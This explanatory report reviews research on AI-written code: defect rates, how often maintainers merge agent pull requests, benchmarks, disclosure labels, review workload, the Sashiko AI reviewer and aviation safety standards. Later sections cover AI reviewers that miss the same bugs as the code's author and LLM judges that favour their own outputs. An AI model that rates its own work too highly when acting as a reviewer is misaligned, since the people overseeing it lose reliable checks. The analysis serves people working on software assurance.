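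These percentages are more informative than the total of nearly half a million, because a few enormous commits produced many of the problems. For example, the researchers lacked data on what happened later in 23 repositories. Subtracting the figures in their tables shows that these repositories account for only 47 commits but 19,466 problems, or about 400 per commit. The researchers also checked 99 problems by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm.

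Some of the problems were real bugs that could stop a program. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script failed when it reached that line. A maintainer fixed the bug three weeks later.

#### How many problems persisted

Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old, so most of those that disappeared probably did so quickly. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, a handler that ignored all errors was fixed within hours. An undefined variable in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, lasted 42 days. A web request without a time limit, which Devin added to another project in December 2024, was still there when the researchers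 looked.

A problem that disappeared was not necessarily fixed. The researchers counted it as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file. They also searched every branch, so some of the problems they counted as gone may have been on branches that nobody merged.

Their hand check gives another reason to treat the overall survival rate of 22.7% as rough. The accuracy they report implies that about 48 of the 99 problems they checked had survived, roughly twice that rate. Those 99 came from a small set of commits and may not be typical, but the survival rate clearly depends a lot on which commits one samples.

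#### The missing human baseline

Liu and colleagues deliberately did not compare AI commits with human ones, because undisclosed AI code would have made any "human" group unreliable. Readers therefore can't tell from this study whether 9.1% is high. Human developers also introduce code smells, and the paper cites earlier research by Tufano and colleagues showing that these can stay in a project for a long time.

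The paper compares the problems AI commits introduced with those they fixed, which is the closest it comes to judging whether AI-written code is worse. AI commits removed 7,069 more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness problems than they fixed and about 1.5 security problems for each one they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI tools are good at simple cleanup and worse at changes that require a deeper understanding of the program.

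That may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it, because new code brings new problems whoever writes it. The paper cites work by Digkas and colleagues, who found that this kind of debt builds up mostly when developers add code. A human team that added features at the same rate might well have a ratio of 1.5 too.

### Direct comparisons of agents and people

The clearest difference between agents and people is that maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found this when they compared agent and human pull requests from the same popular repositories. Watanabe and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, between pull requests that developers created with Claude Code and human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers also merged the Claude Code pull requests less often,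 but still merged most of them, many after human revisions.

Comparing each developer's agent-written code with their own matters because a maintainer's decision depends heavily on who submitted the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) tried to predict which pull requests maintainers would merge, and found that facts about the submitter mattered most, for both human and agent work. A study that compared a trusted developer's own code with a stranger's agent-written code would partly measure maintainers' trust in the submitter.

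A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. Ehsani and colleagues (2026) read rejected agent pull requests and found that most went unmerged because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. Only the last reason is clearly about the code. Another study covered in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* used a language model to sort the rejections and found that, when a reviewer had commented, the main reason was that the code didn't work. Many rejected pull requests have no reviewer comments, so the two findings are compatible.

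#### Defects and maintenance

The most useful result on what happens to code after merging comes from Rahman and Shihab (2026), as cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). They followed code over time and found that developers changed agent-written code less often than human-written code. But the changes to agent-written code were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, a pattern that human-written code did not show.

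Agent code could have the same number of bugs as human code even if a larger share of the changes to it are corrections. As an invented example, suppose developers later changed 20 of every 100 agent-written functions and 30 of every 100 human-written ones. If 60% of the changes to agent code and 40% of the changes to human code were corrections, each group would have 12 corrections. The agent code would have just as many bugs, but developers would have extended it less often.

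The evidence on complexity is also mixed. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared changes in 807 repositories that had adopted Cursor with changes over the same period in projects that hadn't. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, development sped up only temporarily, but the code stayed more complex. In Li and colleagues' case study of a single project, however, agent pull requests changed the code's complexity less often than human ones did. Both findings could be right, since a project can become more complex because it receives more changes, even if each change is simple.

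#### Security

The 22,687 security problems that Liu and colleagues counted include code that is harmless now but could become dangerous later. One rule, about file paths that an attacker might be able to influence, produced 38% of them. In one of their examples, Copilot wrote a command in a way that would let an attacker run other commands, but only if outside input ever reached it. In a more serious example, Copilot built a database query directly from a table name that the user supplied, so an attacker who controlled the name could read or change data. That code stayed in the project for several weeks.

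In an early study of Copilot that is still cited, Pearce and colleagues found critical vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code it wrote for security-sensitive tasks. They chose tasks where mistakes were likely and tested a tool far weaker than current agents, so the 40% is now mainly of historical interest. Neither this figure nor the 1.7% of commits in Liu and colleagues' study measures how often human developers would have made the same mistakes.

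### How well models meet maintainers' standards

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures whether an agent's code is good enough for the maintainers of a real project. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version gave an agent a copy of a project and a description of one issue, and the agent worked alone. The benchmark graded the result with hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, covering whether the code worked, whether it broke anything else and whether it followed the project's conventions.

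The requests in version 2.0 are informal and incomplete, like real ones. Some of the criteria check what Cognition calls "thoroughness". If a developer reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A developer who asked for the pump's dose limit to survive a restart would presumably also want it to survive a battery change, but many coding tests wouldn't check that.

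Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The gap between Fable and Carbon may partly reflect settings, because Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at a much higher level. But Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than it did one step down. A commit trailer that names the model wouldn't record which setting the developer used.

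The 49.1% is easy to misread as the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Some criteria are "blocking", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The rest receive a weighted score on the full list. Since no solution can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable's must have passed the blocking criteria, if all tasks count equally. If those solutions scored 80% on average, then about 61% passed:

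```
0.491 / 0.80 = 0.61
```

Stricter criteria can also change how models compare. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, they scored 45.5% and 17.7%. A team that had chosen Kimi K3 because it was cheaper and only about ten points behind would have had good reason to reconsider.

These scores rank models against each other, and human developers might not score perfectly either. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and checks of the merged code often found cases its developers had overlooked. In one project, Cognition's automated audit found a security vulnerability in the human-approved code. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which skills buyers think are important.

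### Why fair comparisons are difficult

#### Different tasks

Developers don't hand out work to agents at random. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 92% of Codex's documentation changes but only 45% of Copilot's pull requests overall. They generally accepted maintenance work more often than new features or bug fixes. An overall acceptance rate therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks, and the mix can even reverse the result. Here is an invented example with 100 pull requests from each group:

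| | Documentation | Bug fixes | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84% |
| People | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75% |

The agents did worse on both kinds of task but better overall, because they mostly did the easy kind. Researchers can compare agents with humans within each kind of task, but this only partly solves the problem, since "bug fix" covers both a misspelt menu item and a fault that appears once a month under heavy load.

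How developers use an agent can also affect how good its code looks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Codex's pull requests contained fewer commits than human ones. Developers may work with Codex privately and submit only a result they like, which would help explain both the fewer commits and Codex's high acceptance rates. An agent whose drafts appear in public pull requests would look worse even if its final code were identical.

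#### Untypical disclosures

Every AI commit in Liu and colleagues' study carries a visible trace, so the study provides little evidence about AI code from developers who removed the traces. That code could be better than average if the developers rewrote so much of it that they no longer thought of it as the AI's, or worse if Kicinski is right that careless contributors to the Linux kernel are the ones who leave off the label.

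#### Changing models

Studies of agents go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues collected their best-known set of agent pull requests in 2025, and the agents that developers use now are much stronger. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compares agents with people quarter by quarter, which is fairer than pooling several years, but its results still describe the models in use at the time.

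One might expect problems to have become rarer as models improved. Liu and colleagues don't test this, but their figures allow a rough check:

| Age of the commits | Commits | Problems introduced | Problems per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 21,421 | 1.2 |
| 6–9 months | 56,955 | 89,135 | 1.6 |
| 3–6 months | 79,986 | 111,551 | 1.4 |
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 242,793 | 1.6 |

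The newest commits introduced slightly more problems each than the oldest. This doesn't show that the models got worse, because newer agents take on larger jobs, and longer commits have more lines that can contain problems. A few enormous commits could also have skewed any of these averages. But the table doesn't support the idea that better models had already solved the problem by early 2026.

#### Review before merging

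Merged code has usually been reviewed, so its defects depend on the reviewers' skill as well as the author's. If reviewers caught nearly all of an agent's mistakes, its merged code could be as reliable as human code even if its drafts were far worse. The reviewers would spend more time on those drafts, which a count of defects doesn't measure.

Sometimes no person reviews the code, or at least none leaves a record of doing so. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Among reviewed pull requests, 58% of the agent ones and 53% of the human ones had only AI reviewers, while 8% of the agent ones and 25% of the human ones had only human reviewers. A difference in defects between the two groups could therefore come from how the code was reviewed rather than how it was written.

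### Do the findings apply to safety-critical code?

The findings on correctness transfer badly to devices like the pump. Liu and colleagues studied only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, but manufacturers write most software for pumps, brakes and flight controls in languages such as C. Undefined variables made up 82% of the correctness problems in the study. Python reports an undefined variable only when the program reaches that line, whereas a C compiler won't build a program that contains one. However, C programs can corrupt their own memory, a fault that Python mostly prevents and that Liu and colleagues had no reason to look for.

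The study also counted only problems that automatic tools can find. A manufacturer that runs such tools on every change, and blocks the change until someone deals with the warnings, would catch most of these problems before they reached a patient. Finding the remaining faults would require knowledge of the device. For example, if an agent reloaded the pump's dose limit in millilitres per hour where the rest of the code expected milligrams, every variable would be defined, so the tools would report nothing.

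Average rates also matter less for safety-critical code. About five of every 1,000 AI commits in the study introduced a correctness problem. That rate might be acceptable for a web-scraping tool, since users will report a crash and someone can fix it the next day. A pump maker has to worry about the worst of the five, and neither an acceptance rate nor a benchmark average shows how bad that one is.

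Cognition's tasks come from open-source projects, but they may still be relevant to safety-critical code, because incomplete fixes are dangerous in any language. A patch that restores the dose limit after a restart but not after a battery change could pass its tests and leave everyone believing the fault was gone. Safety-critical projects usually have more detailed specifications than an informal request on GitHub, which should help an agent, but a specification will cover the battery change only if someone thought of it when writing it.

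The findings apply more directly to code that tests and controls AI systems, since developers write much of it in Python. The most common problem in Liu and colleagues' study, with 41,374 cases, was overly broad error handling, as in the ArchiveBox example. In a photo gallery, this might cause a missing picture. Suppose an agent wrote the same pattern into a script that grades a model's answers to dangerous questions, and the script failed on unusually long answers. It would skip them without a warning, and they might be the ones with the most detailed instructions for causing harm. If so, the model's developer would underestimate the rate of dangerous answers.

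## Who should review AI-written changes, and does disclosure help them?

Someone other than the author should review any AI-written change that could hurt people. An AI reviewer can help, preferably one that runs on a different model from the one that wrote the code. Disclosing only that the author used AI does little to help either kind of reviewer. They also need to know what the AI did, what the author checked and which model the author used.

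### Do people judge code differently when it has an AI label?

Researchers can test this by showing reviewers identical code under different labels. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) did so with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly labeled each piece as written with or without AI, and as written by either a junior engineer or a very senior one.

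The AI label made no measurable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the seniority label led them to think a junior colleague had written it.

Earlier experiments, which Butler and colleagues summarise, found that people penalised AI involvement. In a study that predates large language models, Huang and colleagues scanned engineers' brains during code review and found that they rejected more patches when these were labelled as machine-written. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on work ranging from data analysis to creative writing, and found that people who disclosed AI use lost trust even when they had used it only for proofreading. Gai and colleagues tested engineers at a large Chinese technology company, who rated authors 9% less competent if those authors had used AI.

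The effect sizes below are differences in average ratings of the author's competence, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Reviewers | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Gai and colleagues | All | −0.31 |
| Gai and colleagues | Had not adopted AI | −0.46 |
| Gai and colleagues | Had adopted AI | −0.02 |
| Butler and colleagues | All | −0.07 (could be chance) |

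Familiarity with AI probably explains most of the difference. Only 41% of the engineers at the Chinese company had adopted AI tools, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code at least occasionally. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, however, the penalty shrank but didn't disappear among people who liked technology.

The Microsoft result is less conclusive than it looks. The AI label was one line in a commit message, and the researchers didn't check whether each engineer had noticed it. Some clearly had, since engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code and in 7 of 236 on the rest. But the study can't rule out a penalty of up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If a quarter of the engineers missed the label, a true penalty of 0.31 standard deviations would have been measured as 0.23, which is within that range. Microsoft also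 sells an AI coding tool and employs most of the researchers.

The result is still fairly reassuring for a contributor deciding whether to disclose. It is less reassuring for a maintainer who wants disclosure to direct review, because the engineers also left no more comments on the AI-labelled code than on the unlabelled code. The label may therefore not have directed their review.

Records of real reviews give mixed evidence on whether AI-written changes get more scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests with a company's "created-by-ai" label drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. This fits Kraishan's finding of about 23% more questions on commits that credited an AI tool. However, *Comprehension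 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organisations that work on AI typically reviewed AI pull requests less often than other ones, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

The most useful experiment would measure whether reviewers find more bugs when they know that AI wrote the code, but none of these studies seems to have measured this. Butler and colleagues planted bugs but reported only ratings and numbers of comments.

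### The case that disclosure adds nothing

Kernel maintainers such as Pinchart used the AI tag to decide how to review a patch and how soon. In *AI disclosures provide no value*, Sean McArthur (2026) argues that maintainers don't need such labels. McArthur, who writes open-source software in Rust, finds AI output easy to recognise because the prose has "a certain smell" and a new contributor sends far too much code. McArthur may still merge the code, depending on whether the work is good and whether the person has done good work before, but the words "Generated with Claude" don't affect that decision.

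Kernel developers' behavior offers some support for this. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* describes two large sets of AI-assisted patches from well-respected developers. Reviewers received them very differently from the many AI-assisted patches sent by unknown people. The reviewers were evidently responding to something other than the label, which was the same in both cases.

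If maintainers can't tell whether AI wrote a change, not caring is a reasonable attitude for a web library, and McArthur more or less endorses it. It works less well for software that controls a pump. Maintainers who rely on their sense of what AI code looks like never learn about the AI code they miss. In 2025, a maintainer accepted an undisclosed AI-written patch from Levin, who had an excellent reputation, and was surprised to hear where it came from.

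A developer's reputation also depends on how they work. Suppose a developer has written careful C by hand for ten years, then starts submitting an agent's code at three times the old rate. That record shows that the developer can recognise good code, but not that they still read all the code they submit. A maintainer would find out about the change in method through disclosure.

Maintainers may also rely on an author's job title, which is a poor substitute for reputation. The Microsoft engineers knew nothing about the authors except their rank, and it influenced their opinion of identical code. Newcomers have no such title, and they also lack a record of good patches, which is much better evidence.

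McArthur is right about the bare label, because a reviewer can't act on "Generated with Claude". A more specific disclosure, such as "Claude wrote the fix and the test, and I haven't tried a battery change", gives the reviewer somewhere to start, whatever the author's reputation.

### More changes than people can read

Disclosure helps only if someone has time to act on it. He et al. studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that each engineer should merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI.

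| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company achieved its doubling, though it took ten months. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5-fold to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra load mostly by approving without comment.

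The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, in the organisations it covers, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI pull requests and 46% for the others. So reviewers now give less attention to human code too. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a kernel reviewer stepped down over the volume of poor AI patches.

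#### What reverts miss

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after AI use rose. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

If the percentage of pull requests that are reverts stays the same while the total grows, the number of reverts grows too. For example, if 2% were reverts, there would be 20 in a month with 1,000 pull requests and 62 in a month with 3,100. That may be fine for a company whose customers can reload a web page, but a hospital cares about the number of faulty pumps rather than the percentage of updates that are faulty.

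The measure has other gaps, most of which He and colleagues acknowledge. It counts pull requests that undo something but doesn't track what happens to each AI-written change. Developers often repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and they rarely revert code that is merely hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the change, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. If a pump fix fails only after a battery change, for example, nobody will revert it until a battery runs down.

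#### Reviewing by risk

The team behind Claude Code has gone further than most in cutting human review. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, report that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code and does most of the reading as well. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's session.
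2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security.
3. Software estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. Anthropic's own staff use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a change that goes wrong.

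Between June and September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. Twice as many changes at 60% of the old rate gives 1.2 times as many reverts, so the number of bad changes that someone caught probably stayed about the same. Anthropic sells the tools that do this review, so it has an interest in the result. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that one pull request had more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the team admits it lacks one control it wants.

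It makes sense to use risk to decide which changes a person reviews, because a spelling correction needs less attention than a change to the dose limit. But the team's tolerance for missed bugs depends on the last step, which is switching off faulty changes quickly. A pump maker can't switch off a faulty dose limit in every hospital within minutes, so it should send far more changes to a person.

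### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes after a run of outages in its online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off [...]* (2026) carries the opening of that story, which quotes an internal briefing note listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the rule would have applied to changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

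Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting (Fortune, 2026).

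It is therefore unclear whether anyone at Amazon ever planned the rule, and there is no good evidence that it took effect, so it isn't a sound precedent for senior review of AI code. Amazon did announce a narrower requirement after an earlier incident in its cloud business. The Stack quotes it as "mandatory peer review for production access" and points out that Amazon didn't define a peer.

If the reported rule applied only to AI-written code, it would have missed the one incident that Amazon links to AI, because in that incident the tool gave advice and a person acted on it. Any such rule also relies on junior engineers to admit that they used AI, even though this means waiting for a senior colleague. The Claude Code team's system avoids this problem because it is based on what a change could break.

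### Sashiko, the kernel's AI reviewer

Google engineers built Sashiko to review patches to the Linux kernel, and it is now a Linux Foundation open-source project. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* explains that the system monitors the kernel's public mailing lists and works like a team of specialists, covering areas such as security, memory use and the timing of parallel operations. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) write that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects.

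In The Register's *Sashiko* (2026), the project reports that its system found 53% of 1,000 past kernel bugs, the best published hit rate. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the result is better than it sounds. The developers found false alarms harder to measure. Based on limited manual checks, they put the rate "well within 20 percent range" and considered most of those cases a grey area.

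Kernel developers have argued about the false alarms ever since. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) describes a dispute between Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko mandatory for memory-management work, and Lorenzo Stoakes, who found it too noisy. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment.

The hit rate per review can be much higher than the hit rate per comment. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews identify exactly one real bug each. Its hit rate is 60% per review but only 20% per comment, and the patch's author has to work through 24 wrong comments to find six bugs. LWN's *Exelbierd* adds that most reviews keep to the patch, but those that discuss older code around it often do so several times, so the author can end up with a list of bugs that other people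 introduced.

Many developers think Sashiko's reviews are worth the false alarms. Theodore Ts'o wrote in May 2026 that the developers of the ext4 file system first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the patch author and the maintainer, and were satisfied with the false alarm rate. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on LWN, pbonzini (2026) reports that Sashiko found six things worth changing in one patch series, including a few small bugs. pbonzini also points out that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but "we just call them questions".

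### When two reviewers miss the same bug

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches bugs the first one misses. Let *m₁* and *m₂* be the probabilities that each reviewer misses a given bug. If their misses are unrelated, the probability that both miss it is *m₁* × *m₂*. But their misses may be related, because some bugs are hard for everyone to find. The correlation ρ between their misses is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same bugs.

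For two yes-or-no events, ρ is the amount by which the true probability of both exceeds *m₁* × *m₂*, divided by the square root of *m₁*(1−*m₁*)*m₂*(1−*m₂*). Rearranging gives:

```
P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))
```

If each reviewer misses 10% of bugs, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Per 1,000 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
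| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

When the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5, more than five times as many bugs get past both of them as when it is zero. A second reviewer who missed 55% of bugs, but whose misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's, would be just as useful as the one here, who misses only 10%, so a team that picks its second reviewer by accuracy alone can easily pick the wrong one.

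Sashiko's test provides part of this calculation for people and AI together: Sashiko missed 47% of bugs that people had already missed. If people miss 10% of all bugs, then both miss 4.7%. The test didn't cover bugs that people catch, so we can't tell from it whether Sashiko's misses are correlated with people's. If Sashiko missed only 20% of all bugs, and people missed 10%, ρ would be about 0.23.

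#### Programs written separately can fail together

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

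The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on about 1,250 cases, compared with about 125 expected if failures were independent. On a few cases, as many as eight versions failed. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made related mistakes, even though they hadn't copied from each other.

#### Do language models make the same mistakes?

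Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to make the same errors even when different companies built them.

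That 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it would be a mistake to use it as ρ in the formula. Answering exam questions is also different from finding bugs, and the models have changed a lot since. Still, the result suggests that switching to another company's model reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

An AI reviewer may also rate its own work too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scoring summaries of news articles gave their own summaries higher scores than human judges thought they deserved. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges also favoured other models whose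 mistakes resembled their own. These experiments used older models and mostly prose or exam answers, so the size of the effect in code review today is unknown.

Starting the reviewer in a new session, as the Claude Code team does, removes one source of shared error, because the reviewer doesn't see the first agent's plan, which may contain wrong assumptions. But both sessions have the same training, so if the first wrongly assumes that a pump's memory keeps its contents through a battery change, the second probably will too.

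Using several models can catch more bugs or reduce false alarms, depending on how their findings are combined. Posch reports that kernel developers run several frontier models on each patch to weed out invented bugs. Suppose two models each miss 10% of bugs independently. If the system reports everything that either model finds, it misses only 1% of bugs but passes on both sets of false alarms. If it reports only what both find, it passes on far fewer false alarms but misses 19% of bugs. Maintainers who get more comments than they can handle will want only the findings both models agree on, while the maker of a drug pump should probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer bugs.

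Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A reviewer who reads an AI summary that describes the dose limit as "restored after power loss" may not think to ask about the battery. Reading the code before the summary would avoid some of this influence, as would checks that don't involve a language model, such as pulling the battery out of a real pump. Safety standards for aircraft software already require someone other than the author to perform some checks.

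### What a reviewer needs to know about the author

| Fact | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| What the AI did | If it wrote both the code and the tests, write a new test without looking at either |
| What the author asked for | Check whether the request itself left something out |
| What the author checked, and what nobody has tested | Start with the gaps |
| The model and its version | Choose a different model for the AI review |
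| Who answers for the change | Ask that person questions, and look at their earlier work |

Most of this information fits in a short note on the pull request. The table leaves out the author's job title because the Microsoft engineers judged identical code differently when they saw the title. Review tools could easily hide the title until the reviewer has finished.

Whoever assigns an AI reviewer needs to know which model wrote the change, because otherwise they may unknowingly give Claude's code to Claude. People dismiss the model's name as advertising more often than any other disclosed fact, and a human reviewer working alone can't do much with it unless that model has a known weakness. The AI reviewer doesn't need the name, and might be fairer without it.

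The kernel's developers dropped the model's name from their disclosure tag in July 2026, just as AI review was becoming routine. Someone running Sashiko on Gemini can no longer tell from the tag whether Gemini also wrote the patch. Running several models on every patch partly makes up for this, but costs more than choosing one suitable model. Many contributors could supply the name just by keeping Claude Code's default trailer.

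## What do safety standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices demand of AI-written code?

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices require the same of AI-written code as of any other code. The manufacturer must trace it to a requirement, test it and, for the riskiest software, have someone other than the author check it. The main standards are DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62304 for medical devices. All three predate coding agents, and none requires the manufacturer to say whether a person or a machine wrote a given line.

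The safety standards cover tools that write code. Such a tool can introduce errors, so the manufacturer has to either catch them afterwards or show that the tool can be trusted not to make them. Engineers call the second option tool qualification. Nobody seems to have a practical way to qualify a language model as a code writer, so a manufacturer that uses one has to check everything it writes.

### Aircraft: DO-178C

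Aircraft makers already use AI coding tools for some of their work. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes a software engineer who uses one called Code Assistant, but doesn't specify whether any of the resulting code runs on an aircraft.

DO-178C is not a law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that airborne software meets the regulations, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has matching guidance. The standard sets a software level according to the worst thing that a failure could cause:

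| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the manufacturer has to show, for example that the source code meets the detailed requirements. "Independence" means that someone other than the author does the checking.

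If a rule limits how far an aircraft's elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, can move at high speed, the manufacturer breaks the rule into detailed requirements and records which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. The records also link code back to requirements, so code that no requirement called for is easy to spot. This is useful with coding agents, which sometimes add things nobody asked for.

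The tests have to come from the requirements and not from the code. Engineers then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The elevator code might contain this line:

```
if (speed > 250 && !override) { limit_elevator(); }
```

Three tests are enough here: high speed with the override off, low speed with the override off, and high speed with the override on. If no requirement led to a test with the override on, either a requirement is missing or the override shouldn't exist.

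Where the standard requires independence, someone other than the code's author must write the tests based on the detailed requirements. The rule was written for human authors. If one developer has an agent write both the code and the tests, the sensible reading is that the developer is responsible for both, even if the agent wrote them in separate sessions, and that the tests aren't independent.

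#### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* gives the basic rule that a manufacturer must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step required by DO-178C, unless someone verifies the tool's output. The amount of evidence needed depends on the software level and on what the tool does. The tool qualification levels below come from LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, and TQL-1 is the strictest.

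| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Does one check and justifies dropping others | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Does one check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent belongs in the row for tools that write part of the software, because its mistakes could end up on the aircraft. An AI reviewer only checks code, so it would normally need TQL-5. But if the manufacturer also used its review to justify running fewer tests, a reviewer of Level A or B code would need TQL-4. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several filters to catch errors, and that a tool used in this way removes one of them.

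From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's requirements have to describe everything the tool does. They should also identify how it can fail and what it does in each case, and its developers have to test it against these requirements. This is feasible for a program that translates diagrams into C by fixed rules, and makers have qualified some such programs. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can list all its functions or all the ways it can fail. The same prompt can also produce different code on different days.

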